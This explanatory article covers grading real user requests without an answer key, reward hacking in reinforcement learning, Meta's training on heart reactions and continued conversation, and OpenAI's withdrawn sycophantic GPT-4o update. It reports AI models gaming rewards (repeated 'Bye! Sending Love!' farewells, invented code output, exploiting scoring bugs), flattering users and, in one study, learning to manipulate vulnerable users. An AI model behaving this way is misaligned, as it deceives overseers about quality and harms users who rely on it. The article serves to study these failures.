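# Grading real user requests when the correct answer is unknown

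## Why real user requests are hard to grade

Developers improve and compare language models by giving them tasks and scoring the responses. Many of these tasks have a known correct answer or outcome, which researchers call *ground truth*. For example, a mathematics problem has a final number, and a programming puzzle has inputs with known outputs.

Companies that run chatbots and coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands on a user's behalf) can also build training and test tasks from the requests their users type every day. A task built this way is a *production-derived task*. Such tasks are attractive because they sample what people want from the product, but they seldom come with an answer key. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists this as a drawback of monitoring live systems, which shows what users do but provides no ground truth for grading.

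A *grader* is a program, model or person that turns a response into a score or a pass/fail verdict. If the correct answer is known, the grader can compare the response with it; otherwise, someone has to decide what the grader should look at instead.

### What a real request leaves out

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from two standard coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It found that 88% of the real requests contained little or nothing beyond a problem statement, versus 7% of the benchmark problems. Only about 5% of the real requests stated the behaviour the user wanted or the reason for wanting it, which is information a grader would need. A typical request is "Server crashes on empty input, fix it". Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes an even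 sparser test task, a pasted stack trace (the error report of a crashed program) followed by the single word "fix".

A request that leaves out details can have several acceptable answers, as well as wrong ones that seem plausible. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 recorded coding sessions, describes an agent that took a request for pagination to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted pages to click through. According to Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, benchmark makers usually handle such gaps by either penalising correct alternatives or adding invented requirements until only one solution is left. Careful drafting doesn't fully remove the problem. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, classed 29 of one benchmark's 113 prompts as underspecified, although the benchmark's creators had written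 the prompts from scratch and reviewed them.

Chatbot requests are even more open-ended. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort 37,426 real queries. The result was 26,070 open-ended queries, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and 8,817 with a single valid answer. They also collected 25 independent human ratings for each of a set of responses, and existing graders matched those ratings less closely where the raters' preferences differed. Anthropic's guide defines a good test task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, but many real requests would not meet that definition, however expert the judges.

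A request may also depend on files, earlier conversations or habits of the user's company that the grader never sees. Tang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a model to find breakdowns between developer and agent in session logs. The model reported 29,896 breakdowns, but a second check upheld only 16,118 of them. One recurring error was blaming the agent based on material missing from the log. Context also changes over time, so the right answer to a question about today's cheapest flight may be wrong tomorrow. Jain lists reproducing tasks that use external services as one of the unsolved problems.

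### How a score changes a model

*Reinforcement learning* is the training method that makes grading matter so much. The model under training is the *policy*, so called because it amounts to a rule for choosing responses. One round goes like this:

1. The policy produces several responses to the same request.
2. A grader scores each of them. The score is the reward.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers inside the model, so that responses which scored above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely.

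In a common version, training encourages or discourages response *i* according to its *advantage*, A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation, where r<sub>i</sub> is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the group's rewards. If one response in four passes, its advantage is about +1.7 and each failure's is about −0.6. If all four pass or all four fail, the group provides no training signal.

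The reward is nearly always a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for the quality the developer wants. The responses in each round are *on-policy data*, which means the current version of the model being trained has just generated them. The grader therefore has to score new responses throughout training, and some may be unlike any in the sample its makers tested it on.

### Three substitutes for the answer key

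*Outcome signals* are later user behaviour read as evidence about a response: a thumbs-up, a complaint, an edit that the user keeps or undoes. They come from the person who had the need and knows the context, but they are limited. Anthropic's guide describes explicit feedback as sparse, self-selected and rarely accompanied by a reason, and Tang and colleagues point out that the chat log doesn't show when a developer silently rejects the output or repairs the code by hand. The signals that are recorded can be ambiguous. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the changes users saved to their projects. The figure was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code, which could mean that the code was better or that users checked it less carefully.

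Users also react only to the responses they see, while training generates thousands that nobody will see. Developers therefore train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict a human judgement or user reaction, and use its prediction as the reward. To compare whole versions of a system, they can run an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares what they do. This measures real behaviour fairly, but it takes days or weeks, and it is hard to tell from the results why one version did better.

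A *rubric* is a list of written criteria for one task, usually weighted, that a grader marks as met or not met. The grader is usually a language model, called a *model grader*, LLM judge or verifier. It can read the response and often the *trace*, the full record of the attempt, including tool calls and their outputs. Rubrics can therefore cover qualities that no program can easily measure, such as whether an explanation is clear. But they miss anything their author didn't think of, and a model grader that only reads may accept a claim that running a test would have refuted.

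A third option for code is the *hidden test*, an executable check that the agent cannot see while it works. Test writers commonly start from the *reference patch*, the code change that was actually accepted for the request. A hidden test shows what the submitted code does on the inputs the test covers, but it misses much of what makes code usable. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that functionally correct code often could not be used as it stood, because of missing tests, formatting or general quality. One researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain for the research group Epoch AI made the related complaint that many solutions pass the unit tests, but some involve much better design decisions than others.

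### One request, three verdicts

Suppose a developer at an accounting firm asks a coding agent to "make the export faster". The export writes a client's transactions to a spreadsheet and takes forty seconds. The agent adds a cache that stores each finished spreadsheet and reuses it for the next hour. The first export still takes forty seconds, but every repeat within that hour takes less than one second.

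The developer tries the export twice, sees the second one finish immediately, keeps the change and clicks thumbs-up. A grader using the outcome signal would count this as a success.

The rubric for the task has four equally weighted criteria. The change should reduce export time, leave the spreadsheet's columns unchanged, come with an explanation, and be based on a measurement of which step was slow. A model grader reads the trace, finds no such measurement, and marks the other three criteria as met, for a score of 0.75.

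The hidden test comes from a reference patch where a human programmer replaced thousands of small database queries with one large one. The test starts a fresh copy of the program and allows five seconds for a single export. Because the cache is empty in a fresh copy, the export takes forty seconds and the response fails outright.

The right verdict depends on how the firm's staff use the export, which nobody wrote down. If they export the same report repeatedly while preparing for a meeting, the cache is a decent answer and the hidden test is too narrow. If they export once after each correction to the accounts, the cache will give them old figures, and both the thumbs-up and the 0.75 are mistakes. The developer may find that out a week after the signal was logged.

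### False passes and false failures

A grader can go wrong in two directions. It can accept a response that does not do the job, a *false pass*, or reject one that does, a *false failure*. (The research literature says false positive and false negative.)

Graders often fail good answers even when they have an answer key. According to Anthropic's guide, the company's Opus 4.5 model scored 42% on a benchmark whose grader, among other faults, rejected "96.12" because the key had "96.124991…". The score was 95% after the bugs were fixed and the agent's working setup was made less constrained. In another test, the model found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the test marked it as a failure.

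Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that whether a grader is too strict or too lenient depends on what it checks and who made it. Programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, while model graders mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a model grader passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and failed 16.2% of the right ones, while a rule-based program passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of the right ones. Tests that cover too little of a program's behaviour let faulty code through.

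### Ranking finished models and training new ones

A grader with a moderate error rate can often still rank models correctly. Let *a* be the share of bad responses that the grader passes and *b* the share of good ones that it fails. A model with a true success rate of *s* then has a measured rate of *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*s*. If both error rates are 10%, a model with a true rate of 60% measures 58%, and one with a true rate of 50% measures 50%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the order stays the same, provided that the grader has the same error rates on both models.

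Random errors also do limited damage in training, because they shrink the difference in reward between good and bad responses without reversing it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions and reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Another model in the same experiment collapsed with 30% flipped, so this tolerance isn't reliable.

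Real graders tend to err in patterns, such as wrongly passing responses that contain a certain phrase, have a certain layout, or confidently claim success. In an evaluation, this affects only the responses that happen to fit the pattern. But training rewards those responses, so the policy produces more of them in the next round. This happens even if the policy has no information about the grader except its scores. It helps explain why *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of graders for mathematics, found that model graders were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit once a policy trained against them.

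The result is *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy reward without raising the quality it stands for. If the hidden test timed the export function but never opened the spreadsheet, a policy could score perfectly with code that returns immediately and writes nothing. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents leading models exploiting bugs in scoring code or subverting task setups.

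Two sets of controlled experiments show that the direction and pattern of a grader's errors matter. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on long decimal sums with known answers and deliberately introduced errors into the grader. When the grader failed every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and went on improving after a delay. When the grader passed anything containing the word "python", a model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% in that experiment, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. The initial error rate did not reliably predict the harm. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer passed fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models.

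Training can make a behavior common even if it was at first too rare for a reader to be likely to notice. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports on a small model that wrote stories about an ancient forest and received an undisclosed bonus for using the word "Tuesday". The word appeared in 0.16% of stories before training and in 47.7% after 100 training steps. Someone who read a hundred of the early stories would have had about an 85% chance of never seeing it. The effect was milder in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with sums, where rare triggers tended to disappear if they accompanied worse-than-average answers. "Tuesday" probably spread more easily because the story prompt set no other constraints that competed with the bonus. All of this evidence comes from small models and artificial faults, so it shows more about the mechanism than about how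 often it operates in commercial training runs.

Egashira and colleagues also found that using a faultless grader at every tenth training step was enough to rescue most runs that had stalled, while runs that had collapsed needed it at every second step. Such a grader exists for arithmetic but not for requests like "Make the export faster", so developers are left with the more laborious approach that Gupta and Joshi recommend, which is to measure the grader's errors on the policy's own responses at both the start and the end of training.

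## How Meta trained chat assistants on emoji reactions and continued conversation

Meta has published detailed accounts of training two chat products on what users do after a response. One is Meta AI, a general-purpose assistant, and the other is a service where people create AI characters and talk to them. Meta used these outcome signals because much of the conversation in both products is open-ended.

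### Why hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a response to add a heart emoji. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training one of Meta's Llama language models to earn more hearts. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive a heart, but Meta has enough traffic to make that sufficient for training. The meaning of a heart is also fairly clear, whereas a follow-up question can come from interest or confusion.

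To check whether reactions were linked to long-term satisfaction, the researchers looked at retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Controlling for several factors, such as the number of prompts the user sent on the first day, they found that the odds of retention were 8% higher when the share of first-day responses with a heart was ten percentage points higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

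This compares a newcomer who put a heart on one response in ten with a similar newcomer who gave none. The two may differ in other ways. For example, someone who already likes chatbots may both give hearts and come back the next week. If so, getting that person to give more hearts would not improve retention.

### Training a model to predict hearts

Han and colleagues built a dataset of one million examples from live traffic. Each contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 if the response got a heart or 0 if it didn't. They raised the share of hearts to 10%, about a hundred times the natural rate, because a classifier trained on the natural mix could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart. They then took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and replaced its output layer, which normally produces words, with one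 that produces a single probability. They called the resulting reward model P[Love].

In random pairs of responses from 5,000 later conversations, one with a heart and one without, P[Love] gave the one with a heart a higher score 85% of the time. Its scores hardly depended on length, so longer responses would bring the policy little extra reward. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data made little difference, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

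The 0 label is the weakest part of the data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that a reaction is recorded only when a user both likes the response and chooses to react, so a missing reaction doesn't necessarily mean the user disliked the response. How willing users are to react also varies with the kind of conversation. In their example, users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy anything from casual chat, however much they enjoyed it. Han and colleagues found that hearts, by contrast, were concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

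A classifier trained on hearts therefore learns a product of two probabilities:

P(heart) = P(user likes the response) × P(user reacts, given that they like it)

Suppose 90% of users like a correct answer about tax, and one in 2,000 of those leaves a heart. The chance of a heart is then 0.045%. If only 60% like a gushing farewell, but one in 200 of those leaves a heart, the chance is 0.3%. The farewell scores almost seven times as high, even though fewer users like it. Wang and colleagues propose a training method that separately estimates how likely users are to like a response and how likely those who like it are to react. The method worked well in tests on existing rating datasets with simulated missing reactions.

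Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, while hearts come from unrelated conversations. To test whether this was another weakness, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of pairs, discarded one response from each, and trained a reward model on the rest. The model was only 3% less accurate at picking the better response. However, every response in that dataset had been deliberately judged, so the experiment did not test the effect of missing reactions.

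### Forecasting live reactions

Before training a policy on P[Love], the researchers checked whether the score predicted how often users would give hearts. They took ten versions of the assistant that Meta had already compared in A/B tests and calculated each version's average P[Love] on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured changes in the rate of hearts, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta could use the score, alongside other checks, to stop the release of a version that users would like less.

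None of the ten versions had been trained to raise P[Love], though, so the correlation supports using P[Love] to compare finished models but not to train new ones.

### Adding hearts to the reward

Training combined P[Love] with two reward models built from the judgements of paid annotators, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each of the three had its own set of prompts. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on P[Love] was 0 for a baseline version, 0.1 for a "moderate" one and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one. For each prompt, the policy, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, produced four responses. The training algorithm picked the one with the highest reward and made responses like it more likely. A penalty limited how far the policy could move from the original model. Training took around 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128.

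Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
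| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one. The 28% rise is far larger than chance would produce, but the 9.7% rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

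The helpfulness score has no natural zero, so a percentage fall in it means little. Score differences can instead be converted into preference probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula, which was used to train the helpfulness model. Under this formula, an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). The aggressive version's deficit of 0.25 corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline response about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. Safety violations rose by more than one percentage point in both versions. The paper's introduction describes the gain of up to 28% as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with the aggressive version's results.

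The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed.

### "Bye! Sending Love!"

Users often end a conversation by leaving a heart. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version began to close conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" even when the user wasn't leaving. In one logged exchange, the user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time.

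Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat its farewells in this way. But the share of responses containing "bye" had already almost tripled in the moderate version, and one of its sample responses answers a greeting by telling the user it was nice chatting. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The change seems to have been gradual, and at the lower weight it was harder to spot by reading transcripts.

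The researchers had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with retention, but a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye may well drive people away. They reported only hearts from the A/B test, so we can't tell whether retention rose too. Han and colleagues suspect that this kind of hacking trades long-term engagement for short-term approval.

To address this, Meta's researchers tried several weights and favoured the moderate one. They also suggest giving a response credit for P[Love] only if its helpfulness score is high. In the original set-up, P[Love] had its own prompts, where responses got no helpfulness score that could count against a pointless farewell. Under the new rule, a goodbye should earn credit when the user is leaving but not when the user has just said hello.

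### Predicting whether the user continues

Meta's goal for the second product, its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, was to increase engagement itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, which Meta developed from Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta measured engagement in seven-day A/B tests. *Engagement breadth* is the share of periods in the test week during which a user was active, averaged over all users. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all.

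Depth can be misleading on its own. If a new version drove away casual users, average depth among those who remained would rise without anyone chatting more. Breadth would usually reveal the loss, because it also counts inactive users.

Both numbers arrive too late to serve as a reward in training, so Nie and colleagues mainly used a preference model instead. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry formula on annotators' choices between two responses, where the annotators picked the more engaging one. They also trained a set of *user signal models* on production logs, each of which predicts one user action:

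- sending another message within ten minutes
- a heart
- a thumbs-up
- a thumbs-down
- written feedback on the response

A user signal model reads the character's description, the conversation so far and the new response, and outputs a probability *p* that the action will follow. Its training minimises the following loss, where *s* is 1 if the user took the action and 0 if not:

L = −[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)]

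If the model predicts an 80% chance that the user will continue and the user does, the loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. If the user leaves, the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so the model minimizes its average loss by matching its probabilities to how often the action occurs. P[Love] uses the same loss.

Continued conversation is an attractive signal because it labels every response, while only one in a thousand gets a heart. But Meta already had evidence of its risks. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, and used them to pick the best of 20 candidate responses. Picking the response most likely to get a reply raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5% and of unfriendly ones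 from 9% to 12.5%, and human judges liked the results no better than the originals. People reply to provocations as well as to good conversation, and a label that records only whether they replied can't distinguish the two. When the researchers instead selected for a joyful reply of at least five words, controversial messages fell to 8.5% and the judges preferred the new responses to the originals.

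### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a version of the character model, Nie and colleagues calculated its *win rate*. They gave the old and new versions the same prompts and counted how often the reward model preferred the new response. They did this separately for prompts from ordinary users and for internal traffic, which came from contractors, researchers and content specialists. These are the results for the eight versions after the public launch, with changes in engagement measured against the version then in use:

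| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

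V12 had the highest win rate on user traffic, but breadth didn't improve and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with reinforcement learning having pushed the policy towards kinds of responses that the reward model scored unreliably.

Other results in the paper suggest how easily that could happen. A preference model trained on data up to October 2024 agreed with annotators on only 51% of the pairs from interactive chats in the next batch, barely better than chance. A model whose training included that batch agreed on 63%. The reward model continually needed new judgements because both the conversations and the responses kept changing.

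After V12, the team adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and began to treat a large gap between win rates on user and internal traffic as a warning. The paper says that V13 to V15 stayed below the limit, but its appendix puts V14 at 68.1% on user traffic, and V14 had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 was also above 65% and did well. With one clear failure in eight releases, there is little basis for setting the limit at exactly 65%. V12 stands out much more clearly in the gap between user and internal traffic, which was 27 percentage points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version.

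### Four biases in user signals

In a small study, the user signal models' predictions for continued conversation and thumbs-up largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues decided against using them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, citing the V12 failure and four biases that a policy could exploit.

The first is *delayed feedback*. Users tend not to react to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and save their thumbs-up for the concrete answer later. If someone asks for a weekend itinerary, a character that asks about the budget gets no reaction to that message, while one that immediately writes a long itinerary may get a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up model therefore favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions. The drop in follow-up questions in Han and colleagues' experiment may have a similar cause.

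*Ending bias* produced "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the classifier associates pleasantries with approval. Nie and colleagues connect this bias to the flattery that OpenAI found in ChatGPT after a GPT-4o update.

The ratio of positive to negative labels also differs between uses of the product, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 90% of the ratings in romantic role-play are positive, compared with 60% for image requests. A classifier can then predict ratings fairly well, even on held-out data, by recognising the type of conversation rather than learning what makes a response good. But this doesn't help it choose between several responses to the same image request, and it might give the highest score to one that sounds slightly romantic.

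The last problem is *confounding context*, in which the classifiers gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the latest response. If a user has just written "this is amazing!", almost anything the character says next will get a high score, even though the user was praising an earlier message.

Correcting the grader doesn't remove every bias. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not increase the reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The team then began cleaning the training prompts too.

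### Why Meta kept the signals for ranking

Nie and colleagues did keep the predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up for *rejection sampling*. In this step, a model writes several candidate responses to each prompt from user traffic. A reward model scores them, and the best one goes into a training set if its score is above a threshold. The next version of the model learns to imitate the responses in this set. The models that predict user signals provide additional scores for the ranking, alongside the preference model's.

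Ranking limits the damage from a biased score. All the candidates answer the same prompt, so a bonus that comes only from the user's earlier mood or the type of conversation applies to all of them and mostly cancels out. Ranking also restricts the choice to responses that existing models have written.

Repeating the selection matters even more. Suppose one candidate response in a hundred ends with a needless farewell, and such responses are always ranked first. Choosing the best of eight would put farewells in about 8% of the selected responses. If the policy learned to match the selected responses' rate after each round, the share would reach about 47% in the second round and 99% in the third. Reinforcement learning repeats this loop many times in a single run. Han and colleagues also picked the best of several responses, but over thousands of steps with a policy that kept changing.

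Meta rebuilds its rejection-sampling data for every version of the character model, so a bias could still accumulate across versions. But weeks pass between versions, and each one goes through offline checks and an A/B test, which give the team a chance to notice it.

### Engagement and benefit

Han and colleagues justify training on hearts by their correlation with retention, and Nie and colleagues treat engagement as the goal, but neither retention nor engagement is the same as being good for the user. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that approval at the end of a turn and continued use of a product can both conflict with a person's long-term interests, especially when the person wants help with relationships or hard decisions. Training on hearts had one of its largest effects on relationship support.

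The best experimental evidence on this comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted Llama 3.1, from the model family Meta's characters started from, to make it more or less inclined to build a relationship with the user. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the colder ones, but no more helpful. The difference in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

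Even so, people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in AI companionship. Their emotional and social health was no better than among people who used the colder versions. People's desire to come back can evidently grow without any measurable benefit to them. A seven-day A/B test also covers the period when a warm personality appeals most.

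Retention has a related weakness when used to validate other signals. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering model rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. If flattery makes people both rate a model higher and want to use it again, a correlation between ratings and retention is not evidence that either reflects the quality of the advice.

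Explicit ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude show a similar tension. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 rated interactions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or take over their value judgements or personal decisions. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, often with regret, but above average when they had come to believe something false. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response.

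None of this shows that Meta's engagement gains harmed people. Kirk and colleagues found no damage to health from the relationship-seeking versions compared with the colder ones. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use was associated with lower well-being later on, but the associations were very small and observational. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of media consumption in which some changes to a platform's content that raise engagement make users happier, while others make them less happy.

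At least part of the growth in engagement probably reflects a better product, because some changes gave users more of what they asked for. Between V2 and V8 of the character model, the share of responses that violated the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Adding image generation on request raised engagement breadth by 1.7%. Nie and colleagues describe the service as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being. Engagement is reasonable evidence of entertainment, but they report no measure of loneliness, regret or time taken from other activities. Han and colleagues say that hearts are a practical proxy and that they don't claim to optimise true satisfaction. Their only measure of whether responses were useful, the annotator-based helpfulness score, went down.

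Meta already assigns users to versions at random, so it could survey the same groups several weeks later. The results couldn't serve as a training reward, because they would arrive too slowly and be too hard to trace to single responses. Han and colleagues report that even retention is difficult to predict from responses. But a survey could show whether one version left people better off than another.

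An average could still hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. In some runs, only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, and the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. To detect similar behavior toward real users, Meta would have to examine the results for vulnerable people separately.

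## ChatGPT's thumbs-up reward and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI used a reward based on user reactions directly in reinforcement learning, which Meta's character team had avoided doing. The reward came from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI added it while training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was so *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

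### What the update contained

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. A model first learns to imitate good responses, then goes through reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like them. The weights of these signals shape the model, but OpenAI did not publish them.

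The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a milder example. When a user mockingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

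OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage and user feedback. That night, to reduce the flattery, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### How an added reward weakens an existing one

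OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if nobody touches the primary reward. Suppose the total reward for a response is

R = r<sub>primary</sub> + *w* × r<sub>thumbs</sub>

where *w* is the weight on the thumbs reward. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the policy writes one flattering answer and one candid answer. In this invented example, the flattering answer scores 0.2 lower on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on the thumbs reward. Its total advantage over the candid answer is therefore −0.2 + 0.5*w*, which is positive once *w* exceeds 0.4. The primary reward still penalises flattery by 0.2, but training now favours it.

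Flattery can become more common well before that point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training that limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. It multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e<sup>βR</sup>, where β measures how strongly training pushes for reward. If 10% of answers are flattering at the start and β is 10 (also invented numbers), the result depends on the thumbs weight as follows:

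| Thumbs weight *w* | Flattering answer's total advantage | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 3.9% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | 23% |

With a weight of 0.2 on the thumbs reward, the candid answer still gets the higher reward, but flattery ends up more than twice as common as it would be at a weight of zero.

By the same arithmetic, changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose *w* is 0.3, so the flattering answer loses by 0.05. Another change, tested without the thumbs reward, cuts the primary grader's penalty for that answer from 0.2 to 0.12, and the answer still loses. When the developer combines the two changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.03.

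How much a real primary reward penalises such answers is an open question, but Sharma and colleagues offer some evidence from Anthropic. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to endorse a doubtful belief or take over a personal decision, and sampled 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses that a standard preference model scored highest barely changed how often Claude did what the prompt invited. Claude's users gave such conversations more thumbs-ups than average, so if a primary reward is that neutral, even a small weight on user approval could make these answers more common.

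Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. The developer would then need a grader that detects when a response agrees with the user.

### Why the review approved the update

OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

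OpenAI then ran A/B tests, looking at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told them that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Most of this evidence measured again what the new reward had encouraged. If a developer trains a model to earn thumbs-ups and an A/B test then finds more thumbs-ups, the test confirms that the training worked on real users. This is useful because a policy can learn to score well with a reward model without pleasing users. But the test can't show whether users are approving of better answers or of flattery, since both would raise the number of thumbs-ups. The return rate has the same weakness, since flattery can raise it too.

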